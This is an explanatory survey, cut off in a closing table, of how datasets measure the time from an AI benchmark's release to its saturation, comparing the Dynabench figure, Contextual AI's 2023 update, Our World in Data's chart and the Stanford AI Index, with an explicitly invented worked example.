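# Datasets of the time from benchmark release to saturation in AI

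## What a release-to-saturation interval measures

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when systems have improved so much that the best of them score nearly the same, close to the highest score achievable in practice, and the test can no longer distinguish between them. The release-to-saturation interval is the time from a benchmark's publication to the event that a given compilation of these intervals counts as saturation.

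Many people who follow AI believe that these intervals have shrunk a great deal. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a platform for continually renewed tests, gives the standard wording of this claim. It states that machine learning models used to need "decades" to surpass estimates of human performance on benchmark tasks, but routinely do so within "just a few years" on newer datasets. One of its examples is GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, which saturated within a year even though its creators thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the day.

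Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of a yearly survey of the field, gives an even shorter interval, with tests meant to stay hard for years now "saturated in months". A few pages later, the same chapter gives "only a few years" as the useful life of many tests that their designers had made harder. Both can be true only if they refer to different tests or use different rules for when a test is saturated.

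### Benchmarks, best scores and human baselines

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines an AI benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that together represent some task or ability, and that a community of researchers typically chooses as a shared way to compare models. The test data are inputs paired with the desired outputs, and developers are supposed to keep them separate from their training data. The metric turns a model's outputs into a number, such as the percentage of correct answers.

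A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores on a benchmark, and *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluation practice, describes it as the typical way to display results. Dated entries yield a state-of-the-art curve, which traces the best score reported up to each date. The curve never falls, and it rises only when a new system beats the record. It rose steeply for MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose subjects range from history to genetics and international law. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best language model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023.

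0% and 100% are poor reference points for a curve of benchmark scores over time. Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that even the best conceivable model might never reach 100%, because some test items are mislabeled. The highest score reachable in practice is the benchmark's ceiling, which is unknown for most benchmarks.

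A human baseline is the score attributed to people on the same benchmark, however it was obtained. Benchmarks often lack one. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Only 49 reports gave a human baseline, 47 of them as a number. Only one report stated how much time its human annotators had.

### Where the clock starts and stops

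The interval can start on the date of the paper that introduced the benchmark, the date outsiders could first download the data, or the date of the first recorded score. These dates can be months apart. A compilation also needs a starting score from which to measure progress. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, the 2023 update of the *Dynabench* figure, uses the best baseline in the benchmark's own paper. Ott and colleagues use the first result in their database, which they call the anchor.

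For the end, compilers choose among four events.

The oldest choice is the human-level crossing, the date on which the best AI score first equals or passes the human baseline. Kiela and colleagues had this event in mind when they wrote of decades and years. It is easy to explain to outsiders, but it leaves out every benchmark without a human baseline, which is more than half of those in the *HumanVQA* audit. It also may not mark the end of a test's usefulness. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, object that models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another. On some tasks, the human score is not a natural stopping point. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of tests that measure how much an AI system can speed up a numerical program, where scores can go well beyond a person's best effort.

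Other compilers pick a fixed score. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, count a benchmark as saturated once a model has reached 80% accuracy. By this rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks they took from the model announcements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were saturated. The rule is quick to apply and needs no human data, but it ignores differences in how many of a test's items are faulty. A model that scores 80% on a test with almost no faulty items still has room to improve, whereas if a quarter of the items are faulty, a model may never reach 80% without cheating.

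A fixed threshold can also combine a score with a share of tasks. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), a study of robot-manipulation tests, calls a benchmark saturated when the best control program has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. By this rule, benchmarks that were hard at release took 7 to 21 months to saturate. The interval was zero for the "clean" task set of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, because the model π0.5 met the threshold at release.

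The third event is a plateau in the state-of-the-art curve, when the best score stops or nearly stops rising. This measure requires no human baseline or agreed threshold score, so it suits large collections such as the one Ott and colleagues assembled. But a compiler can recognize a plateau only some time after it begins, and has to decide how long to wait before recording one.

Akhtar and colleagues use the fourth, the loss of statistical separation among the top models. Every benchmark has a limited number of items, so a model's score depends partly on which items happen to be included. Once the gap between the leading models is smaller than that chance variation, their ranking carries little information. The saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how hard it is to distinguish the top five scores from one another given that variation.

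### One invented benchmark, four intervals

Suppose a research group publishes a benchmark of 1,000 questions in January 2020, with the data and the first scores in the same paper. The group reports a human baseline of 87%. About 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys, which puts the ceiling near 95%. These figures and the scores below are invented.

| Date | Months since release | Best score | Fifth-best score | End event |
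|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 0 | 45.0% | 31.0% | |
| January 2021 | 12 | 62.0% | 52.0% | |
| January 2022 | 24 | 62.6% | 56.0% | |
| July 2022 | 30 | 81.0% | 70.0% | Fixed score of 80% |
| March 2023 | 38 | 88.0% | 81.0% | Human baseline of 87% |
| January 2024 | 48 | 93.0% | 86.0% | Curve flattens |
| September 2024 | 56 | 93.4% | 91.6% | Top five no longer separable |
| January 2025 | 60 | 93.6% | 92.4% | |

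The table shows when the first two end events occur. If flattening means that the best score rises by less than one percentage point over the next twelve months, the interval ends at 48 months, though nobody could have known this before month 60. The score rises by 0.6 points from January 2024 to January 2025.

Separation takes a little arithmetic. If two models answer a share *p*₁ and *p*₅ of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

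√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₅(1 − *p*₅)/*n* ),

and a gap smaller than 1.96 times this figure could easily be chance. (The formula ignores the fact that both models answer the same questions, so it is a rough test.) In January 2024 the threshold is 2.7 points and the gap between first and fifth place is 7, so the benchmark still separates the leaders. By September the threshold is 2.3 points and the gap 1.8.

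The same score history has thus produced intervals of 30, 38, 48 and 56 months. Someone who timed an older benchmark by loss of separation and a newer one by the 80% rule could report that the interval had almost halved, even if both benchmarks had identical score histories.

### Saturation and stagnation

Between January 2021 and January 2022, the best score rose by only 0.6 points. A compiler who applied the flattening rule in January 2022 would have recorded a release-to-saturation interval of 12 months, even though the best system still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

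A benchmark stagnates when its best score stops rising before it reaches the ceiling. Ott and colleagues list three reasons why the curve of best scores may go flat: the technology may have stopped improving on the task, researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores may have reached the ceiling. Only the last is saturation. The curve looks the same in all three cases, and scores on a stagnant benchmark can start rising again. On a benchmark called PROTEINS, Ott and colleagues found that the best score stayed almost flat and then rose sharply, which they read as a possible sign of a late breakthrough.

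Even when a benchmark is successful, loss of interest is hard to rule out as a reason its scores level off. Deveci and Ataman observed that once a company's models score high on a benchmark, its later models tend to appear on it less often or not at all. The end of the score curve may then be flat because nobody submitted the scores that would have raised it.

Akhtar and colleagues make a similar distinction in defining their end event. They call a benchmark stagnated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated when those models are also near the ceiling. The second condition matters most for short tests. If the invented benchmark had contained 100 questions instead of 1,000, the threshold in January 2021 would have been 13.7 points, and the top five models, which scored between 52% and 62%, would already have been indistinguishable after a year. The cause would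 have been the test's small size rather than mastery of the task. Akhtar and colleagues concede that the two states are often hard to tell apart in practice, since good estimates of a benchmark's noise and ceiling are rare.

### Why people compile these intervals

Anyone who plans an evaluation needs some idea of how long the test will last. Companies use benchmark scores when they decide whether to deploy a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a part in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A test that no longer separates models helps little with either decision. In May 2026 Epoch AI declared GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with "remarkable staying power", clearly saturated, along with many other text-only reasoning tests. The replacements Epoch AI proposes,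 such as tests with images, longer tasks or answers that are hard to grade, take test builders more time and money to make.

People also use the intervals to gauge how fast AI is improving. Contextual AI reports that scientists and publications, including *Science*, adopted the *Dynabench* figure as a quick way to show accelerating progress. This use deserves more suspicion than the first, because an interval depends on how close the best systems were to saturation at release as well as on the pace of AI. If the invented group had held its 1,000 questions back until July 2022, the same systems would have crossed the same human baseline after 8 months instead of 38, with no change in the speed of progress.

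The evidence on whether intervals have shortened comes from five kinds of compilation. Kiela and colleagues drew curves for a handful of well-known benchmarks and updated them in 2023, and Our World in Data republished the result. Stanford HAI's AI Index gives each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. Ott and colleagues extracted the histories of 3,765 benchmarks from Papers with Code, a public repository of research results. Snapshot studies, such as those of Deveci and Ataman and of Akhtar and colleagues, record the state of many language-model benchmarks at a single date. The fifth kind is a database of dated scores, such as Epoch AI's, which links each result to the model's release date so that others can compute intervals under any rule they prefer.

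All five have to deal with benchmarks that had not reached the end event when the compilers collected their data, so that only a minimum for the interval is known. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* includes one, the robot benchmark RoboDojo. Four months after its release, the best control program had an expected score of at least 50% on only 44% of the tasks. A compilation that drops right-censored cases will make recent intervals look shorter than they are.

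## Hand-picked curves: the Dynabench figure, its 2023 update and Our World in Data's chart

The best-known evidence that AI benchmarks saturate faster than they used to is a line chart that Kiela and colleagues published in 2021, with curves for six benchmarks. In 2023, three of those researchers and Kawin Ethayarajh added six newer language benchmarks in the Contextual AI post *Plotting Progress in AI*. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends, turned the enlarged set into an interactive chart in April 2024. Each version builds on the one before, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

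### The 2021 figure and its purpose

The caption of the 2021 figure mentions only "popular benchmarks". *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding* (Potts, 2021), a talk by one of the Dynabench authors, includes the same kind of plot with a legend that names six benchmarks. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, ImageNet of photographs to sort into categories, and Switchboard of recorded telephone conversations to transcribe. SQuAD 1.1 contains questions whose answers appear in a Wikipedia passage, and SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. GLUE is a collection of language tasks.

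Each curve starts at −1, the benchmark's initial performance, and crosses zero when an AI system passes the human score. If the curve starts at the benchmark's release, the horizontal distance between those two points is the time from release to saturation. The main text of the paper has no table of these distances, so readers have to measure them on the figure or look for them elsewhere.

Members of the Dynabench team stated some of the intervals in writing. In Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the post that launched the platform, Adina Williams gave about 18 years for MNIST, about six for ImageNet and about one for GLUE. In *Dynatask*, Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) gave "several years" for MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet, and "about a year" for SQuAD, GLUE and GLUE's harder successor, SuperGLUE. Ruder, who was not on the team, read the figure as showing more than 15 years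 for MNIST or Switchboard and about a year for GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*.

None of these figures quite amounts to the "decades" in the paper's opening sentence. MNIST falls short of two decades by Williams's count. Only Switchboard supports the word, counted from the 1992 paper that introduced it. Speech systems matched human transcribers 24 or 25 years later, in 2016 or 2017, depending on which of two disputed human error rates one accepts. But the data behind Our World in Data's version begin in 1998, so the Switchboard curve there must start at least six years after the benchmark's release.

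Kiela and colleagues give no rule for choosing the six benchmarks. The figure includes only benchmarks on which AI systems had passed the human score by 2021. The three older ones test digits, speech and photographs, while the three newer ones all test written English, so the drop in the time taken to pass the human score, from many years to one, could partly reflect a difference between fields. Williams herself singled out language processing as the field that "currently suffers most from rapid benchmark saturation".

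The Dynabench paper used the figure to argue for a platform of changing tests, rather than to time AI progress. It argued that models quickly saturate fixed tests while remaining weak at the abilities behind them. Potts illustrated this weakness with an experiment by Jia and Liang (2017), who added one irrelevant sentence to SQuAD passages. One model correctly answered John Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but switched to Leland Stanford after a made-up sentence about a player of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added. Of the 16 systems tested, the one that scored highest on the original passages fell from 81.1 to 39.4, and none scored above 46.6 on the altered ones.

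On Dynabench, people write examples intended to fool a current model, and others check that the examples are valid. The researchers then train a stronger model, replace the old one with it and repeat the process. In the four language tasks that Kiela and colleagues first set up, confirmed model errors made up 33% to 44% of the collected examples. They took this as clear evidence that language processing was far from solved, but the rates are high partly because the annotators were trying to produce errors. Adversarial NLI, an earlier dataset built in the same way, provides stronger support. It tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Models that scored above 90% on ordinary versions of this task could not exceed 50% on Adversarial NLI's second and third rounds.

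Kiela and colleagues estimated that examples collected this way cost more, at about $1.00 each for Adversarial NLI against about $0.50 for SNLI, an ordinary dataset for the same task. They argued that the extra expense could be worthwhile if such datasets take longer to saturate. The 2023 post reports that Dynabench's adversarial datasets "remain far from solved", but gives no dates or scores. Because Dynabench keeps replacing its items, the time from release to saturation can be measured only for each round, not for the platform as a whole.

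### The 2023 formula

By 2023 the authors considered their figure "hopelessly outdated". Their update adds SuperGLUE, MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K, HumanEval and BIG-Bench Hard. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of difficult tasks from the much larger BIG-Bench collection. Many of the results come from Papers with Code. The plots' file paths include July 2023, so that month is a sensible cutoff for their data.

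Contextual AI gives this formula for a result *X*:

scaled score = (*X* − Human) / |Start − Human|

*Human* is the human baseline, and *Start* is the best baseline in the benchmark's own paper. The scaled score is the new result's distance from *Human* divided by *Start*'s distance from *Human*, so it is the fraction of the original gap that remains.

On GLUE, for example, the best baseline in Wang and colleagues (2018) scored 70.0. About a year later, Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance at 87.1, so the original gap is 17.1 points.

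| System | Date | GLUE score | Calculation | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline in the GLUE paper | 2018 | 70.0 | −17.1 / 17.1 | −1.00 |
| BERT (Google) | October 2018 | 80.5 | −6.6 / 17.1 | −0.39 |
| XLNet (Google and Carnegie Mellon) | mid-2019 | 88.4 | +1.3 / 17.1 | +0.08 |

BERT closed about three fifths of the gap in the benchmark's first six months. A Microsoft system was the first to pass 87.1, in June 2019.

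The formula works only for scores that rise as systems improve. Speech researchers usually report error rates, the percentage of words a system gets wrong. With these, the results would start at +1 for a poor early system and fall toward zero as systems improved, so the compiler has to convert error rates to accuracies first. The post doesn't mention this step, but the omission doesn't affect the result as long as the compiler converts both the system and human scores.

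Scaling changes how steep a curve looks but not its crossing date, since *X* equals *Human* at the same moment whatever the denominator. If machines start two points behind people on one benchmark and 50 points behind on another, both curves begin at −1, but a one-point gain moves the first curve halfway to zero and the second a fiftieth of the way.

MNIST comes close to the first extreme. When LeCun and colleagues introduced it in 1998, they already had a system with an error rate of 0.7%, and the human error rate is usually estimated at 0.2%. The test has 10,000 images, so under the 2023 rule, moving from −1 to 0 means going from 70 errors to 20. In 2012 Cireşan and colleagues got down to 23 errors, which is −0.06 on the scale. A compiler who counted that as human-level would have put the interval at 14 years instead of Williams's 18, a difference due to three images.

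HellaSwag is near the other extreme. Its best baseline scored 47.3% when the benchmark came out in May 2019, and people scored 95.6%. GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023, which is −0.006 on the scale. Language models had gained 48 points in less than four years, about a hundred times the gap between machines and people on MNIST.

Raw points are not a fair measure either, because the last few errors on a test are often the hardest to remove. Going from 70 errors to 20 removes 71% of them, compared with 57% for GLUE (counting the distance from 100 as error) and 92% for HellaSwag. All three ways of measuring the distance are defensible, but they rank the benchmarks differently. The published curves show only the fraction of the gap closed, so a reader cannot tell how far a system had to go.

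The formula can fail on BIG-Bench Hard. Suzgun and colleagues chose its 23 tasks in October 2022 because earlier models had scored below the average human rater on them. They reported scores of 67.7% for the average rater, 94.4% for the best rater, and 73.9% for OpenAI's Codex model when they prompted it to reason step by step. If *Human* is the average rater and *Start* is the best model result in the paper, the benchmark begins at +1 and its release-to-saturation interval is zero. Contextual AI describes BIG-Bench Hard as the one benchmark where models were still relatively far from human performance, so it presumably used the best-rater score, but its post doesn't include the number.

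### The twelve intervals as of July 2023

The 2023 post has no table of intervals, and its text includes no scores or crossing dates. The intervals below use release dates from the benchmarks' papers and crossing dates from leaderboards and model announcements. The exception is MNIST, whose crossing date is calculated from Williams's figure of about 18 years. For benchmarks with no crossing by July 2023, the interval is the time from release to that month, which is a minimum.

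| Benchmark | Release | First score at or above the human baseline | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | 2016 or 2017 | 24 or 25 years |
| MNIST | 1998 | about 2016 | about 18 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 2015 | about 6 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | January 2018 | 19 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | June 2019 | 14 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | March 2019 | 9 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | January 2021 | 20 months |
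| HellaSwag | May 2019 | Unfinished (0.3 points short) | at least 50 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Unfinished (3.4 points short) | at least 34 months |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | Unfinished (no human score in its paper) | at least 24 months |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | Unfinished (no human score in its paper) | at least 21 months |
| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | Unfinished against the best raters | at least 9 months |

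Several rows depend on the choice of human baseline or metric. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* traces the usual ImageNet baseline, a 5.1% error rate, to the better of two trained annotators. The SQuAD 1.1 date is for exact matches with the reference answer. Under the benchmark's other metric, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, systems first outperformed people in the autumn of 2018, more than two years after release.

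HellaSwag counts as unfinished because GPT-4 scored 0.3 points below the human score. The post calls the benchmark "basically solved", which is reasonable for a gap that small, but GPT-4 did not reach the human level. Some smaller models trained on HellaSwag's own training examples were reported to score at about the human level in late 2022. Counting them could put the crossing roughly 41 months after the benchmark's release.

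The papers that introduced HumanEval and GSM8K report no human score, so the zero line on their curves must come from another source, which the post does not identify. The two rows are unfinished only if we assume that a competent person would solve nearly every problem. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K in March 2023, so with a human baseline of 90%, the GSM8K curve would already have crossed zero.

The table shows that the three benchmarks for which Thrush and colleagues gave "about a year" took 19, 14 and 20 months, closer to a year and a half. Models also took slightly longer than the claimed "within a year" to pass human level on GLUE, although BERT's result had made saturation look near after six months.

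The discrepancy over SuperGLUE is more serious. Contextual AI states that it saturated "even faster" than GLUE, but by the crossing date it took six months longer. In October 2019, five months after SuperGLUE came out, Google's T5 model scored 88.9 against a human baseline of 89.8. The best baseline in the SuperGLUE paper had scored 71.5, so T5 stood at −0.05 on the scale. Contextual AI's claim holds if coming within a point of the human baseline counts as saturation, but a few lines earlier the same post defines saturation as surpassing human performance.

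Going down the table, the intervals shorten dramatically until 2018 and then stop shortening. SQuAD 2.0 has the shortest interval, nine months. Among the benchmarks released after it, SuperGLUE took 20 months, and HellaSwag and MMLU had already outlasted SuperGLUE by July 2023 without a crossing by a general language model. HumanEval and GSM8K had outlasted GLUE. Only BIG-Bench Hard was too young for a comparison. (Google reported an MMLU score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, just above the expert estimate of 89.8%, which would make that interval 39 months.)

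The authors noticed something similar in their curves, writing that the newer benchmarks had "comparatively less steep curves, albeit slightly". They gave two reasons. Models had beaten GLUE and SuperGLUE quickly, so researchers had built much harder tests. Researchers had also begun to test models differently. The systems that beat GLUE had first trained on thousands of examples of each task. After OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a large model could pick up a task from its prompt, researchers increasingly gave models only a few examples (few-shot testing) or none (zero-shot testing).

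On HellaSwag in 2020, for example, GPT-3 scored 79.3% with a few examples in its prompt, while the best specially trained model scored 85.6%. On the 2023 scale these results are −0.34 and −0.21. A curve that switches from specially trained systems to few-shot ones will flatten even if both kinds improve steadily. The change in testing could therefore hide a continued acceleration, though the post includes no estimate of the effect's size.

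The longer intervals after 2018 seem to come mostly from harder tests, on which models started further below the human baseline. The initial gap was 17 points on GLUE and 46 on MMLU, but the best scores rose at similar rates. GLUE's rose by about 1.2 points a month from release until it crossed the baseline, MMLU's by about 1.4 from September 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023, and HellaSwag's by about 1.0 over its first 46 months. These rates cannot establish that progress was constant, because a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on another.

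Contextual AI drew a more limited conclusion from the combined plot: the time from introduction to solution was "still significantly different" from what it had been "before the AI revolution". The table supports this, since even HellaSwag's 50 months are less than ImageNet's six years and far less than MNIST's 18. However, the twelve benchmarks do not show a steady shortening that continued into the 2020s.

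### Whole years and new labels

Max Roser used the original figure in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), before the update existed. He presented it as a chart of AI performance in different "domains", with human performance at zero and initial AI performance at −100 instead of −1. Multiplying the scale by 100 is harmless, although it makes the values look like percentages or test scores. A value of −40 means that 40% of the original gap between AI and human performance remains, whether that gap was half a point or 50 points.

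The current chart, Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, includes all twelve benchmarks. The file behind it, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), gives only the calendar year for each value. The resulting error of up to a year is small compared with MNIST's 18-year interval, but it can be as large as the interval itself for the benchmarks that support the claim of rapid saturation.

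Subtracting one calendar year from another can make a longer interval look shorter. A benchmark released in January 2018 and beaten in December 2019 would count as one year, although the interval is 23 months, while one released in December 2018 and beaten in January 2020 would count as two years, although the interval is 13 months. Among real benchmarks, GLUE's 14 months and SQuAD 2.0's nine both become one year, while SQuAD 1.1 and SuperGLUE both become two. No one can tell from these data whether intervals fell from 14 months to nine or rose from nine to 14.

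The early record is also thin. Between 1998 and 2008, the file has values only for 1998, 2002, 2003 and 2006. From 2009 on, every year has at least one. The long, smooth lines on the left of the chart therefore connect only a few results, and any date read from a line between two results is interpolated.

Our World in Data also replaced the benchmarks' names with the capabilities they are supposed to test. GLUE became "Language understanding", SuperGLUE "Nuanced language interpretation", HellaSwag "Predictive reasoning" and BIG-Bench Hard "Complex reasoning". The notes on the data page explain each choice, and a general reader will get more from "Code generation" than from "HumanEval". But the labels are much broader than the tests. The "Handwriting recognition" curve is based on MNIST, which contains only digits, and the "Code generation" curve is based on HumanEval's 164 short problems.

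The change of names also reverses the point of the original figure. Kiela and colleagues drew the curves to argue that benchmark tasks "are not adequate proxies" for the abilities researchers care about. The GLUE line crosses zero when a system beats a particular human score on a particular collection of tasks. Readers who see the same line labelled "Language understanding" are likely to conclude that machines now understand language better than people do, which the *Dynabench* paper explicitly denies.

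That reading spread along with the chart. *Science* used the 2021 figure in 2022, and that December the World Economic Forum (2022) republished a five-domain version of Roser's chart. ZME Science, a popular science site, later reported on the same five domains and wrote that in some ways "AI is even exceeding human cognition", but added that AI can fail spectacularly outside tests. Its list of domains, from handwriting recognition to language understanding, left out the names of the benchmarks.

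Roser, who was more careful than many who reused his chart, warned in an endnote against overstating the speed-up, because it depends partly on when researchers began to compare machines with people. This applies especially to GLUE, which came out only months before BERT. Scores on an equivalent test from 1998 would have stayed below human level for about twenty years, and the curve would have looked much like MNIST's.

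The intervals are difficult to recompute from these sources. The 2021 paper has a figure, the 2023 post has figures and a formula, and Our World in Data marks its copy of the scores as not redistributable, under Contextual AI's copyright. Its chart still ends in 2023. Our World in Data last updated the data on April 2, 2024, and expects the next update in January 2027.

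## The AI Index: yearly scores as a percentage of a human baseline

The main comparison of AI and human scores for the years after 2023 is the AI Index, the annual report of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) notes that major newspapers and policymakers in several countries cite the Index. Its statements about the speed of progress therefore reach many people who never look at the data.

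### A ratio instead of a gap

The report's main chart of technical progress has one point per benchmark per year:

share of human baseline = best AI score of the year / human baseline × 100%

On Stanford HAI's scale, a score of 105%, for example, means that the best model performs 5% better than the human baseline. Contextual AI's scale starts at the first score and gives the fraction of the original gap to the human baseline that remains. Both scales show models reaching human level on the same date, but they can show very different amounts of progress in the years before it.

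For example, the best score on MNIST, which Stanford HAI does not include in its chart, went from −1 in 1998 to −0.06 in 2012 on Contextual AI's scale, almost the full distance to the human level. As a percentage of the human baseline, the same scores go from 99.5% (99.3 / 99.8) to 99.97%. On a chart, this would look like a flat line at the human level, and a reader might conclude that researchers had nothing left to do in 1998.

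The ratio has the advantage of showing the size of the initial gap. OSWorld tests whether AI agents can complete tasks on a real computer, such as editing files or using several applications together. At first, the best models completed about 12% of the tasks, while computer science students completed about 72%. OSWorld therefore starts at 17% on the AI Index scale. On Contextual AI's scale, OSWorld and MNIST would both start at −1.

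Values above 100% are hard to compare across benchmarks. With the usual ImageNet baseline of 94.9% accuracy, a model at 105% makes almost no errors. On OSWorld, 105% requires a success rate of only 75.6%, so the model still fails about a quarter of the tasks. Low values are also hard to compare. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions, random guessing earns 25%, which is 31% of the human baseline.

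### The eleven benchmarks in the 2026 chart

The 2026 edition's chart has eleven lines and covers 2012 to 2025. Its values aren't labeled, but Stanford HAI offers the underlying data for download. The percentages below are calculated from scores and baselines in the text of the 2026 edition and, for MATH, of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

| Benchmark | Task | Standing against the human baseline |
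|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Sorting photographs | Passed |
| VQA | Answering questions about images | Passed |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | Passed |
| SuperGLUE | English language tasks | Passed |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | Passed |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Passed (97.9 / 90 = 109%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Passed (93.0 / 81.2 = 115%) |
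| AIME | High-school mathematics contest | Reached or nearly reached; no figures in the text |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Just under (88.2 / 88.6 = 99.5%) |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | Under (66.3 / 72 = 92%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | Under, but "close to 100%" |

MMMU's place in the table depends on the choice of human baseline. Stanford HAI compared models with a "medium" human expert, who scored 82.6%, in the 2025 edition and with the best expert, who scored 88.6%, in the 2026 edition. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2%, which is 107% of the lower baseline and 99.5% of the higher one.

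Stanford HAI's own summary does not match the stricter choice. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) states in its list of main findings that several models "meet or exceed" human baselines on multimodal reasoning, which MMMU tests. However, its chapter on technical performance puts the best model 0.4 points below the human baseline.

### Intervals for MMMU, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified

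Like Our World in Data's file, the AI Index chart gives only the year of each crossing. MMMU, for example, came out in November 2023. If the chart uses the 82.6% baseline, MMMU's line crosses 100% in 2025, so the time from release to crossing could be from 14 months (a crossing in January) to 25 months (a crossing in December).

Dated scores narrow down when a model first passed MMMU's human baseline of 82.6%, but they don't all agree. OpenAI reported 82.9% for o3 in April 2025, 17 months after MMMU's release. Vals.ai, an independent testing company whose results Stanford HAI uses in 2026, measured 80.4% for o3. The first model above the baseline in Vals.ai's results was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

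| Benchmark | Release | Human baseline | Evidence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | November 2023 | 82.6% (medium expert) | OpenAI: 82.9% in April 2025 | 17 months |
| MMMU | November 2023 | 82.6% (medium expert) | Vals.ai: 83.2% for a model from November 2025 | 24 months |
| MMMU | November 2023 | 88.6% (best expert) | Vals.ai: 88.2% in February 2026 | At least 27 months |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | About 72% | 66.3% by the end of 2025 | At least 20 months |
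| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | None stated | 76.8% in February 2026 | Unknown |

Later models may since have reached the human baseline on the benchmarks with "at least" intervals. If the next edition's chart shows OSWorld crossing 100% in 2026, that yearly score alone will only place the interval between 21 and 32 months.

The Index can also place a score in the wrong year. In its MMMU chart, Stanford HAI groups Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the models of 2025, but labels the same model "02/26" elsewhere in the chapter. The chapter's highlights also describe OSWorld's rise from roughly 12% to 66.3% as part of the progress agents made in 2025, but the rise took about 19 months. The 12% was the best result when OSWorld came out in April 2024, and the 66.3% belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

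For SWE-bench Verified, a fixed score can replace the missing human baseline. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the time from release to saturation is 15 months under Deveci and Ataman's 80% rule. But the same model scores 76.8% on the leaderboard that Stanford HAI uses, because every model there runs with the same simple agent software. On that leaderboard, no model had reached 80% after 18 months.

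### The SWE-bench Verified statement

According to the technical performance chapter of the 2026 edition, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". In the list of main findings, performance rose to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline", so the figures are shares of a human score, not the share of problems that models solve. Later in the chapter, Stanford HAI puts the leading models' raw scores between about 71% and 77%.

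Neither the chapter's coding section nor its appendix gives the human baseline. If 76.8% is close to 100% of it, the baseline must be near 80%. But the 2024 figure does not fit the scores in the 2025 edition. If both years' scores are divided by the same baseline, a rise from 60% to 100% means that the best raw score in 2024 was 60% of the 76.8% reached in 2025, or about 46%. The 2025 edition lists 71.7% for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, and 64.6% for the next-best system. With o3 as the best of 2024, the share would have risen only from 93% to 100%.

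One possible explanation is that Stanford HAI combined a raw score for 2024 with a percentage of the baseline for 2025. Another is that it used scores from different sources. Anthropic reported 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. With a baseline of about 81%, these scores would give almost exactly the published figures, but this is a guess. Either way, the statement is poor evidence of how fast SWE-bench Verified approached saturation.

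GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, has a similar break between editions. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported a top score of 65.1% for 2024, taken from GAIA's own leaderboard. In the 2026 edition, it used a leaderboard run by Princeton researchers and reported that accuracy had risen from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% in September. That is a gain of more than 50 points in eight months. The gain between the top scores in the two editions is nine points, though that comparison mixes two leaderboards.

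### First-year gains

Stanford HAI measured speed differently in the 2025 edition. Under the heading "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever", it compared 2023 and 2024 scores on three benchmarks introduced in late 2023.

| Benchmark | Best score, 2023 | Best score, 2024 | Gain in points | Share of the gap to the human baseline closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.4% | 78.2% | 18.8 | 81% |
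| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 87.7% | 48.9 | 115% |
| SWE-bench | 4.4% | 71.7% | 67.3 | No baseline |

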